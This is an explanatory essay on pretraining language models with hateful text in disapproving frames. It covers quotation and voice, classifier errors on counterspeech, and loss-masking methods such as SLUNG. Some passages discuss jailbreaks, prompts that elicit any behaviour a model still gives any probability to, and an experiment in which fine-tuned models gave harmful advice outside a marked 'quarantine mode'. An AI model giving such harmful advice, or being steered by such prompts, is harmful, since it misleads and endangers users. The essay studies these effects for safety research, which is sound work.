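# Language models as learners of every voice in a document

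## The argument and the training process it is about

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and forum threads, a good deal of which is hateful or dangerous. The hateful words often appear in a text whose author rejects them. For example, a newspaper quotes a bigot and then somebody who answered him, or a historian reprints a leaflet in order to criticize it. On one view, this disapproving context affects when a model trained on such pages will speak like the bigot, but not whether it can. The argument for this view has four premises, all of which depend on how training works, so this section explains training first.

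### Tokens, prompts and two phases of training

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a model as just a conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which gives a probability for each possible next token $x_i$ based on all the tokens before it, called the context. To generate text, a user supplies a starting text, called the prompt. Software then picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the step with the longer text.

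Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. At each position in each document, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program calculates a penalty called the next-token loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the loss. A model that has gone through only this phase is called a base model.

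Take a report from the invented town of Northtown:

> Mr Hale said, "Northtowners are thieves." Ms Ortiz replied that the crime figures are the same everywhere.

Three people, including the reporter, contributed to these two sentences. In pretraining, the model has to predict "thieves" from the words up to "Northtowners are" and, a little later, "figures" from everything up to "the crime". It gets no separate instruction about whom to believe.

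A base model continues text, even when a person types a question. An explainer from the University of New Mexico compares how two versions of a small model respond to the same message, in which someone feels overwhelmed at work and asks what to do. The base version continues the message as if it were a passage of text, because nothing has marked it as one side of a conversation. The other version has been through chat training, a later phase that many papers call post-training. In this phase, developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model's parameters until the assistant's replies come closer to what they want.

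A base model can act as an assistant without chat training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. This makes a helpful reply the most probable continuation without changing the model's parameters. Much of the argument about Mr Hale applies the same observation in reverse. If the right opening text can bring out a helpful character in a base model, another opening text can presumably bring out an unpleasant one.

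### Why developers keep harmful text at all

Developers delete harmful text from pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that removed sexual and similar material, as well as sensitive personal information. But deletion has drawbacks, which is why a developer might keep such text in an altered form instead.

A model that moderates a forum has to recognize abuse, and one that has never seen any is poorly equipped to do so. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for its abuse. The 4chan text made up between zero and a quarter of the training data. Models that had seen more of it were better at detecting toxic statements, but their own writing was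 also more toxic. When the researchers steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity during generation, however, adding 4chan text, up to a point, made the models less toxic than the one trained only on clean text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on only the inoffensive sentences from toxic Reddit documents did not improve its grasp of toxicity, so models seem to learn to recognize toxicity from the toxic sentences themselves.

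Filtering also loses knowledge, because a filter strict enough to remove every page with racist speech removes a lot of history. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for transforming harmful pages instead of discarding them.

There is also some evidence that deleting harmful text does not make a model much safer. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained one model on safe text only. They gave other models rewritten harmful web text and sample refusals, starting at various points in training. When given the opening of a harmful text to complete, the safe-only base model was the least safe of the set under ordinary sampling. This result calls for caution because the other models had practised refusing and the safe-only one had not, so the comparison mixes the effect of withholding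 harmful material with the effect of adding good examples. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) similarly reports that correcting harmful examples left a model better behaved than deleting them. That finding is for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrow set of examples, and it is unclear how far it carries over to pretraining.

So developers have reasons to keep the page but change the frame, meaning the words or marks around a passage that show who is speaking or how to take it. They can do this in two main ways.

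Rewriting replaces the harmful text with a new version that reports or explains it. A rewriter might turn the Northtown report into a paragraph on how Mr Hale made a baseless accusation against a whole town and why such accusations do damage. The new paragraph may leave out his actual sentence.

Labelling keeps his sentence and adds a marker next to it, such as a special token meaning "unsafe". *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a post from an online forum about AI risk, explains the reasoning most plainly. Developers put good and bad passages between different tags throughout pretraining. When people use the model, its reply starts inside a "good" tag, and the software sets the probability of switching to a "bad" one to zero. The model has then learned the difference between good and bad text, and users see only the good. The four premises are more or less about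 whether it matters that the bad text is still somewhere in the model.

### The four premises

A voice, in what follows, is a source of words within a text, such as its author or a person the author quotes. The argument then goes:

1. Every token counts in the loss, whoever speaks it.
2. Predicting well requires telling the speakers apart and modelling each of them.
3. A frame acts as context, and it shifts which speaker the model expects.
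4. A voice learned in this way stays open to any prompt that makes it likely.

Therefore framing changes which voice is likely, not which voices the model can produce.

In the Northtown report, premise 1 means that the penalty for "thieves" is calculated by the same formula as the penalty for "figures" and added to the same total. The training program will adjust the parameters to make Mr Hale's "thieves" more probable in that spot, even if the reporter despises him or Ms Ortiz argues better. Wang and colleagues state a version of this premise when they write that the standard objective "inherently entangles" the ability to generate text with the ability to understand it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* draws the practical consequence that models which imitate their training data better also imitate its undesirable behaviour better.

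Premise 2 explains why the model should learn anything about Mr Hale in particular. He and Ms Ortiz say different kinds of things, so a model that blended them into one average resident would predict both badly. It can lower its loss by tracking who is speaking and what that person is likely to think. Andreas states this premise cautiously, claiming that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of "other agents mentioned within it". Marks and colleagues make the stronger claim that predicting how a forum thread continues requires simulating the people in it. "Requires" may be too strong, since a model can make some progress in prediction using word frequencies alone. The premise is most plausible for models that predict very well and for differences between speakers that show up in their words.

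Premise 3 is about how context brings out what a model learned in training. The words "Mr Hale said" raise the probability of an accusation, and "Ms Ortiz replied" raises the probability of something more like a statistic. A warning at the top of the page or a tag beside the quotation would be the same kind of context. Andreas is again the clearest source, since he describes an effective prompt as one that specifies the agent to simulate as precisely as possible.

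Suppose somebody gives a model this unfinished prompt: 'Mr Hale, who had never trusted the town, took the microphone and said, "Northtowners are'. Premise 4 is that the model will continue in Hale's manner, no matter how many rebuttals surrounded him in training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give premises 3 and 4 a mathematical form. They treat a model as a weighted mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved sources, whose weights a prompt can change. They prove, under their assumptions, that for any behaviour to which the model still gives a probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out.

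Read literally, premise 4 is close to a tautology, because a prompt that makes a voice likely will tend to bring it out. The conclusion needs a stronger version, usually left unstated, in which such prompts exist for every voice the model has learned and no frame seen in training removes them. It also needs some account of what "can produce" means, because a model that would speak like Mr Hale once in a billion attempts can technically do so, but for most purposes it can't.

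No text seems to set out the whole argument, from the loss on a quoted word to the conclusion about disapproving frames. The numbered version above is a reconstruction from writers who each had some other purpose. Marks and colleagues, for instance, don't claim the idea that a model learns many characters as their own, and they name half a dozen predecessors, but they write about the assistant character and what chat training does to it.

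Among research papers, Wang and colleagues come closest to stating the argument's conclusion. They write that methods that steer a model with special tokens still train it to generate the harmful behaviour and only afterwards suppress it. This leaves the model open to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety measures, especially when attackers have a copy of the weights and can tamper with the tokens. They propose keeping the harmful words visible to the model but removing the training signal on them, which amounts to making premise 1 false on purpose. A reader's comment under *How to Control an LLM's Behavior* makes much the same point, calling the good and bad tags "really cool" but warning that a bug or a leak of the weights could still release the bad behaviour. Both remarks are about labels, not about cases like a quotation in a newspaper, where the frame is ordinary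 prose.

### The rival expectation

Many people who rewrite training text expect more from it than the conclusion allows. They expect a model trained on harmful speech only in disapproving contexts to learn the disapproval too. Maini and colleagues write that their rewritten corpus lets a model learn about events such as the Holocaust "while fully appreciating their tragic consequences". They compare the process to a child's education, in which a teacher introduces and explains hard subjects in a classroom. The idea is that a pupil taught this way learns the facts and a proper attitude to them together. Sam and colleagues describe the aim in drier terms, as keeping the model's knowledge of a dangerous topic while making it less ready to act on that knowledge.

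A less formal version appears in a comment on TurnTrout's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), a post about the concern that models trained on predictions of evil AI may become evil. The commenter, Knight Lee, suggests having an AI insert remarks into such texts saying that the outcome described would be awful and that a good AI would do something better. Later in the same comment, Lee turns against the idea because it may treat the model too much like a person.

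Part of this expectation is compatible with all four premises. If every accusation against Northtown in the training data came with a rebuttal, a model that predicts well would learn to follow accusations with rebuttals, and anyone who asked it about the town would probably get Ms Ortiz's side. Premise 3 implies this. The disagreement is over a stronger form of the expectation, in which the disapproval also changes how the model predicts Mr Hale's own words. The model would then stop producing the accusation, or produce it much less often, even when the prompt names him as the speaker and opens the quotation mark.

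The published methods do not always separate these possibilities. Maini and colleagues asked for rewritten text in which each sentence is safe on its own, so a rewriter has to drop "Northtowners are thieves". Premise 1 then does not apply to Mr Hale's words, because the text no longer contains them. If a model trained on such text fails to speak like him, the cause may be the disapproval in the text or the absence of his words.

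## What counts as a voice in a document

A page contains Mr Hale's own words only if its writer quotes him. The reporter in the Northtown example does quote him, but only summarizes Ms Ortiz. The sentence "Ms Ortiz replied that the crime figures are the same everywhere" gives her point in the reporter's words, and her actual reply may have been longer and ruder. Training on this report therefore gives a model practice at predicting Mr Hale's words but not Ms Ortiz's.

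A source of words counts as a voice if its beliefs, attitude and style help predict what it says next. The most obvious voice in a document is the writer's. But the writer may tell the story through a narrator, and the narrator may quote other people, real or invented. A novelist could let a character she despises narrate a whole book, and perhaps no word in it would show her disapproval.

### Who chose the words and who means them

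The word "speaker" covers several roles, which the sociologist Goffman separated in his essay "Footing" (*Forms of Talk*, 1981). The animator is the person who says the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words express and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but a press secretary reading out a statement may be only the animator. The author may then be a speechwriter and the principal a head of state, as Goodwin and Goodwin (2004) point out in *Participation*.

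Goffman was writing about talk, but in a document the closest equivalent of his animator is whoever puts the words on the page. This gives the following division.

| Words on the page | Who puts them there | Who chose them | Whose position they express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Hale said, "Northtowners are thieves." | The reporter | Mr Hale | Mr Hale |
| Ms Ortiz replied that the crime figures are the same everywhere. | The reporter | The reporter | Ms Ortiz |
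| A sentence quoted from the mayor's speech, which an aide wrote | The reporter | The aide | The mayor |
| Mr Hale's narration in a novel | The novelist | The novelist | Mr Hale, as a character |

The last two columns matter most for predicting the next word, because the person who chose the words has habits of style, and the person whose position they express has opinions that limit what the words can be. But a voice is whatever helps with that prediction, so it can't be defined simply as Goffman's author, since his roles depend on who composed the words and who answers for them. Mr Hale, the novel's fictional narrator, chose none of the words, but he counts as a voice because anyone who has read nine chapters of his narration will guess his next sentence better by thinking about him than by thinking about the novelist.

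It also follows that a voice is not the same as a person. Goffman observes that when people tell stories about their distant past, the "I" in the story is a figure connected to the speaker only by biography. If Mr Hale changed his mind about Northtown and later quoted his old remarks in a memoir, the page would have one writer and two voices with opposite opinions.

### Using words, mentioning them and reporting them

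Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates this with "Jim went to Paris", which uses a name to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name to talk about the name. Mr Hale uses the word "thieves" to accuse people, while the reporter who quotes him mentions it.

According to the encyclopedia entry, the distinction is hard to make precise. On some theories, a writer can mention a word without quoting it, so quotation may not be enough to define mention. The rough version is good enough here if we use it only to judge whether the writer stands behind the words. The words are on the page either way, so a model trained on the page has to predict "thieves".

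A writer who quotes someone directly claims to give their exact words, while a writer who reports indirectly claims only to give the content. Suppose Mr Hale said, "Northtowners are thieves." The sentence 'Mr Hale said, "Northtowners are crooks"' would be false, because those were not his words, but "Mr Hale said that Northtowners were crooks" would still be a fair account of what he said.

Only direct quotation reliably gives a model the bigot's own wording to predict. After 'Mr Hale said, "Northtowners are', the next word is one he chose. After "Mr Hale accused", the next words are the reporter's, probably "the town's residents of dishonesty", in a neutral tone. An indirect report may keep the word "thieves", but it usually changes "I" to "he" and the present tense to the past. A model trained on such reports learns to describe Mr Hale rather than to talk like him.

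Newspapers often combine direct and indirect quotation, as in *Mr Hale said that the town was full of "thieves"*. The encyclopedia calls this mixed quotation and notes that the writer both uses and mentions the quoted words. The model trains on one of Mr Hale's words within the reporter's sentence, so whether a page contains his wording can be a matter of degree.

### Hard cases

Suppose Ms Ortiz tells the reporter, "Mr Hale said to me, 'Northtowners are thieves,' and I laughed." The reporter repeats her words, which include his. Goffman calls this embedding, and it can go several levels deep. In his example "I think that I said I once lived that sort of life", the present speaker reports an earlier self, who was describing a still earlier one. Under the definition, the words about Northtowners belong to Mr Hale's voice, although Ms Ortiz is repeating them from memory and may have embellished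 them.

Sometimes two voices share the same words. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, analysed a recording of Ann telling friends about a visit to a couple's new house. Her husband, Don, had asked the hosts whether they had picked the wallpaper themselves or been forced to accept it. Ann laughs in the middle of quoting him, so quotation marks around Don's question would also enclose her comment on it. Similarly, a writer can mock someone in print by misspelling the words that person chose. Both voices help to predict the same token, so the definition has to allow more than one voice per word.

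A reporter's paraphrase is another such case, since the position comes from the source and the style from the reporter. It can also be unclear whose position it is. Teaching material from the Open University discusses an interviewer who tells his guest that "some newspapers" have suggested she was left to cope on her own. This lets him raise a sensitive point while distancing himself from it. The newspapers may hold the view, or he may, or both. A sentence beginning "Some people say that Northtowners" has the same ambiguity, and a model should allow for each possibility.

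Rebuttals are harder to classify. Suppose Ms Ortiz writes, "The claim that Northtowners are thieves is false." Her sentence contains Mr Hale's word for word, without quotation marks or his name. She chose to write it, and the position it expresses as a whole is hers. It seems best to count this as her voice with a phrase borrowed from his, because she repeats his words in order to deny them, and that purpose predicts "is false". But knowing what Mr Hale tends to say would also help a reader guess which claim she was about to deny. So his voice has some bearing on her sentence, and a model can encounter his wording in a text where he never speaks.

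A forum thread copied from the web without user names still contains different voices, even though nothing marks where one person stops and the next begins. Goffman notes that even in speech "he said" can go unstated. When asked what somebody said, one can answer "Shut the window", and everyone understands that it is not a request. A label makes a voice easier to identify, but the definition does not require one. Two voices must, however, differ in a way that helps with prediction. If two posters hold the same views and write in the same way, separating them does not improve the model's predictions, so for this purpose they are one voice.

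Threads are also where Goodwin's main criticism of Goffman matters most, that he gives the speaker a rich inner structure but reduces hearers to entries in a list. Don, sitting next to Ann as she told her story, timed his smile to the moment when she quoted him and afterwards protested that he had said it "so innocuously". Nearly all of this is lost in a news report. In a thread, however, someone who has just been quoted can defend himself in the next post, and what he says will depend on how the other poster treated his words.

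### How often software confuses these cases

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which label a whole text, rather than from base models, which predict one word at a time. When a classifier mistakes a quotation for an attack, it shows that telling the two apart is not automatic, though a base model might still keep track of who is talking. Developers also use classifiers to decide which pages a model will train on, so these mistakes can affect the training data.

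Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, took 1,826 pairs from existing datasets, each containing a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it (counterspeech). The longest run of words that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.44 words, so the replies mostly borrowed phrases. The researchers then asked several language models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language and, separately, whether it was itself hateful or misinformation.

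GPT-4, the best model overall, mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged fewer of them, 8.9% and 10.2%. It flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the first error leads to the second, though a text that is hard to read could cause both.

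The errors seem to follow vocabulary. Among replies to hate, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of those defending Jews and about 1% of those defending women. It also wrongly flagged 28.6% of the replies that contained quotation marks, which ought to help, and 7.2% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues had expected the higher rate, because people tend to quote the nastier phrases exactly. But the published percentages fit a total of only seven replies to hate with quotation marks, far too few to rely on. The gap for misinformation, 25.0% against 9.8%, rests on somewhat more examples.

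GPT-4 told the cases apart more often when the prompt explained the distinction, gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its false alarms fell to 1.6% for hate and 4.2% for misinformation, and it caught only slightly fewer of the truly harmful statements.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and there is little later evidence about stronger models. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a test made of paired sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, that contain the same slur in different frames. On the 72 pairs that isolate the slur, the best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82% of pairs. A frontier language model scored 100% on the full test, but it had helped write the test, and Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as an optimistic upper bound.

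Their test also shows that people find it hard to separate using a word from reporting it. Its main example of a slur in use translates as "She was called [slur]", which by the ordinary definition reports somebody else's word. The language model reasonably marked two sentence patterns of this type as borderline.

Filters for training data have similar trouble. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four such filters and three guardrails, which are programs that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs, on web sentences mentioning gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the programs disagreed, so these figures don't estimate error rates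 for the web as a whole. The audit also didn't separate quotation from other innocent uses. But one of the filters is a plain list of sexual terms that ignores context, so it could not recognize a quotation.

The most direct evidence about reporting comes from Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They sorted web pages into Safe (unrelated to harm), Topical (discussing a harmful subject, as news and education do) and Toxic (promoting it), then trained a classifier called HarmFormer to do the same. It worked well for sexual content. For hate and violence, only 59% of the pages it marked Toxic were Toxic, and it caught only 44% of the pages that were. Across all the types of harm, most of its false alarms were "reporting" pages, which relay somebody's hateful statement about a target without endorsing it. Mendu and colleagues don't say how many of these pages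 there were. They also say that the GPT-4 Omni prompt that supplied HarmFormer's training labels makes mistakes on the same cases, so the labels are unreliable here.

With that caution, their survey of three million pages suggests that discussion of hate is much more common than promotion of it. In FineWeb, a filtered collection used for pretraining, 3.5% of pages were Topical for hate and violence and 0.3% were Toxic. In Common Crawl, the much rawer source of such collections, 1.2% were Topical and 0.2% were Toxic. These figures count pages rather than hateful words. Not every Topical page quotes a bigot, and a Toxic page may contain far more hateful sentences than a news story does. Still, the figures suggest that framed pages are an ordinary part of the training data.

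The three classes describe the position of a whole page, which is roughly Goffman's principal applied to a document, but they don't list the voices on it. The Northtown report would be Topical, and the model would still have to predict "Northtowners are thieves". If a filter with HarmFormer's weakness mistook the report for a Toxic page, it would delete both Mr Hale's sentence and Ms Ortiz's reply. It would also miss more than half of the pages that promote hatred or violence, and those pages contain no reply.

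## How the training loss treats each speaker's words

A page that passes the filters reaches the training program as a sequence of tokens, with no record of who said what. According to premise 1, the program then penalizes the model for every token by the same rule. This is true of ordinary pretraining, but it is less clear how much it implies about Mr Hale. Some newer training methods deliberately treat tokens differently.

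### One sum for the whole page

For a document with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the next-token loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1}).$$

Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, adding up the log-probabilities of the words on a page gives the logarithm of the probability that the model would write the whole page, word for word, starting from nothing. Lowering the loss on the Northtown report therefore makes the whole report more probable, including the accusation.

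The terms of a sum can go into any groups one likes. If each word is one token and punctuation doesn't count, the report has seventeen. Three are Mr Hale's ("Northtowners are thieves"). Seven give Ms Ortiz's point ("the crime figures are the same everywhere"), although the reporter worded it. The other seven are the reporter's own ("Mr Hale said" and "Ms Ortiz replied that"). So

$$L = L_{\text{Hale}} + L_{\text{Ortiz}} + L_{\text{reporter}}.$$

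The training program never calculates these subtotals, but the split shows that each word counts equally, whichever of the three parts it belongs to. To make Mr Hale's words count for less, a developer would have to multiply $L_{\text{Hale}}$ by a number below one, which ordinary pretraining does not do.

Suppose the model gives "thieves" a probability of 0.02 after 'Mr Hale said, "Northtowners are'. The loss on that word is $-\log 0.02$, or 3.91 with natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 0.30, the loss falls to 1.20, and the total for the page falls by 2.71. Raising the probability of "figures" after "the crime" from 0.02 to 0.30 would reduce the total by the same amount, whatever the reporter thinks of either speaker.

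The size of the adjustment depends on the same probability. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of the token that came next is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Training therefore pushes the score of "thieves" upwards with a strength of 0.98 if its probability was 0.02, and with a strength of 0.70 if its probability was 0.30. An insult that the model gave a low probability gets a stronger push than a predictable cliché.

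The training loss gives equal weight to each word, not each speaker, so someone the press quotes for three words contributes three terms, while a columnist contributes thousands. A model therefore may not learn every speaker equally well. Still, short quotations can add up. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose training documents were in English but occasionally contained a few words of French, such as a quoted saying. With a suitable prompt, the finished model could produce some basic French. The French it learned from appeared inside English writers' sentences, much as Mr Hale's accusation appears inside the reporter's. But nobody in those documents was condemning French, so we can't tell from this case what effect disapproval would have had.

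### Before and after the insult

The frame enters the formula only through the earlier tokens, to the right of the bar, so its position on the page matters. When the model predicts "thieves", its context includes "Mr Hale said" but not Ms Ortiz's reply, which comes later. The context would also include a warning placed at the top of the page.

The insult, however, is part of the context for the rebuttal. Each word in "Ms Ortiz replied that the crime figures are the same everywhere" has its own term in the loss, and each term depends on the accusation that came just before. This is how a model learns to follow accusations with rebuttals, and people who rewrite training text are right to count on this effect of framing.

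But this only affects what the model writes after the insult. A model that had learned the Northtown report perfectly would write the accusation and then the answer, because its low loss on the answer does not raise its loss on the accusation.

The reply could still affect Mr Hale's words indirectly. A model uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so an adjustment that makes "crime figures" more probable in one place will slightly change the probability of "thieves" in others. The formula doesn't determine whether that probability rises or falls.

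### What the loss leaves open

Suppose every accusation against Northtown in the training data comes after a printed warning, and someone later prompts the model without one. The loss contains terms for the probability of "thieves" only given the warning. One model might give the word a probability of 0.30 with or without the warning, and another might give it 0.30 after the warning and 0.001 otherwise. If the two models agree on everything in the training data, their losses are identical, and the training objective does not favor either one.

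Real data usually also includes pages with no warning, on which "Northtowners are" is followed by "mostly farmers" or "proud of the new bridge". On those pages the loss pushes the probability of "thieves" down. A developer can then influence both numbers, at least for prompts that resemble the pages. But users can write prompts that resemble no page in the training data, and the model's behaviour on those prompts depends on how the network generalizes. During training it may have learned to associate the accusation with the warning, with Mr Hale's name, with an opening quotation mark or with any talk of Northtown. All of these would fit the training pages about equally well.

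Premise 1 therefore doesn't establish that a model will speak like Mr Hale once the frame is gone, and disapproval in the training data doesn't establish that it won't. We can only find out by experiment, and experiments suggest that the answer depends a good deal on the details of training.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine bad behaviour to a marked context. They continued pretraining a 120-billion-parameter base model on a mixture that included 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, AI systems misbehave while in a special mode, named with a newly made token, and behave normally outside it. Commentary in each document attributes the misbehaviour to the mode. After teaching the model to hold a conversation, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of dangerous financial, medical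 and sporting advice. In these examples, the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) always put the model in the special mode. The researchers then asked the model new questions without the token.

The frame partly worked. Outside the special mode, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had received the same fine-tuning, with the same system prompts, but had not been trained on the documents. Yet when O'Brien and colleagues told the model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode", without the special token, the rate rose to 51%. "Sandbox" and "simulation" gave 38% and 43%. None of these prompts had produced harmful answers before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, so the words alone did not cause them. The model had learned to associate the bad advice with prompts resembling those in its training, not just with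 the token.

The same recipe did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion parameters. On one with 550 billion, it reduced misbehaviour in general but made little difference to the dangerous advice. The size comparison is not quite fair, because O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the recipe for the 120-billion model. But even on that model, more documents did not reliably help. In a separate series of runs, harmful advice outside the mode was least common, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion.

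They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers instead of showing it examples. Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions sometimes ended differently. With most of the document collections, bad advice spread outside the special mode in at least one run. Because models in reinforcement learning generate part of their own training text, these runs didn't all learn from the same words, which makes them weaker evidence about learning from a fixed set of pages. A mode in which an assistant misbehaves also isn't much like a quotation in a newspaper. We can therefore learn little about Mr Hale from the percentages, but the variation is a good reason not to predict a model's behaviour outside a frame from its training objective.

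### Training on everything except the insult

Developers can also exclude some speakers from the loss, and in most chat training they already do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the usual practice is to set the loss to zero on everything except the assistant's replies. The user's words stay in the context, so the model learns to answer them but isn't trained to write them. The guide gives reasons unrelated to safety: predicting users' questions wastes training effort and may lead the model to memorize them.

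Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to toxic text in pretraining. They call their method SLUNG, for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier first gives every token a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it isn't. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{[l_i=0]}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=1]}\, f(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big],$$

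where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the earlier tokens and each $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when its condition is true and zero otherwise. Low-risk tokens keep their ordinary loss. High-risk tokens get a substitute, $f$, which comes in two versions. Masked SLUNG sets $f$ to zero, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for predicting the word. Unlikelihood SLUNG sets it to $\log(1-p)$, which penalizes the model more as the word becomes more probable. For "thieves", the three rules work out as follows.

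| Loss on "thieves" | At probability 0.02 | At probability 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.91 | 1.20 |
| Masked | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.02 | 0.36 |

If the ordinary loss on the harmful words were only reduced, say to a tenth, the model would still learn them, but more slowly, because the slope of the loss would point the same way. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with images and text, reports that reducing the loss on unwanted sentences worked less well than removing it.

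Masking can separate understanding from production because the model learns them at different points in the text. At each token, the model computes a set of numbers called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token and which later positions can also use. The model learns to produce "thieves" at the previous word, "are". The hidden state at "thieves" then helps predict what follows, including Ms Ortiz's reply. Masking removes the training at "are", but training still pushes the model to represent the accusation well enough to predict the reply.

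Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model with one billion parameters whose developers had filtered its training data heavily for toxicity. They started from a copy that had nearly finished pretraining and repeated the last 1,020 steps, about four billion tokens, mixing in about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed the original filter. By the classifier's scores, 97 million of these added tokens were in harmless sentences, 81 million in possibly toxic ones and 34 million in definitely toxic ones. The masked version removed the loss from both toxic groups. The unlikelihood version penalized only the definitely toxic sentences, because penalizing the possibly toxic ones as well had slightly damaged the model.

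The researchers measured production by giving each model the openings of 2,000 texts and scoring its continuations for toxicity with an automatic tool. They measured recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's hidden states and checking how well it separated toxic from harmless comments.

The model trained on all the Reddit text in the ordinary way wrote much more toxic continuations than any other. The original OLMo, which had seen none of that text, wrote the least toxic continuations but was the worst at recognizing toxicity. Both versions of SLUNG, trained on the same documents, recognized toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and did not show its increase in toxic writing. The advantage remained after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

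Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on harmless Reddit text that the models hadn't seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and it was 17.14 for the masked model and 17.91 for the unlikelihood model. On the more general text of OLMo's own training collection, the models were almost identical. Penalizing toxic Reddit sentences seems to have also made the model worse at predicting harmless ones in a similar style, which is another case of training in one context changing behaviour in another.

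A second experiment shows the separation more clearly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on short answers about invented authors, with the authors' names as the high-risk tokens, and then asked the model questions about those authors.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None on these authors | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
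| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. The masked model usually wrote "she" or "he" instead, although nothing in its training had penalized using a name. It had learned facts about people whom it hardly ever named, but it gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model trained with the ordinary loss. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked only fifteen of its grades against their own.

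The toxicity experiment bears less directly on the question about Mr Hale than it may seem to. The models chose the most probable token at every step, so a voice that would appear only once in a hundred attempts would not have shown up. The prompts were general openings that weren't designed to bring out a particular hateful speaker. The researchers also added the toxic text only at the end of training, to a small model that had already learned to write from trillions of other words. SLUNG largely kept that model from being trained to produce abuse in its last four billion tokens, but it couldn't remove whatever the model had learned earlier. Wang and colleagues say that testing resistance to jailbreaks would require training from scratch, where researchers control all the data.

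In shorter runs with between 20 and 320 million tokens of toxic text, even the masked model's writing became somewhat more toxic as the amount grew, though far less so than with the ordinary loss. Perhaps the classifier missed some toxic sentences. People may also write harmless sentences differently in the middle of an abusive thread, and the model may have learned something from those.

### Masking from the first token of training

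Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted to limit the models' knowledge of medicine, which stood in for dangerous knowledge, so they used a classifier to find medical tokens in educational web pages. For some models they masked the loss on those tokens, as Wang and colleagues had done. For others they also replaced the tokens with a blank marker, which removed them from the model's input as well.

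The largest model trained with the tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole medical documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power about thirtyfold. Taking the loss on medical text out of training would be expected to leave that loss higher, so Rathi and Radford also tested the models with multiple-choice questions. On two collections of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They could still write medical words when a question contained them, but almost always used them wrongly, as when one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

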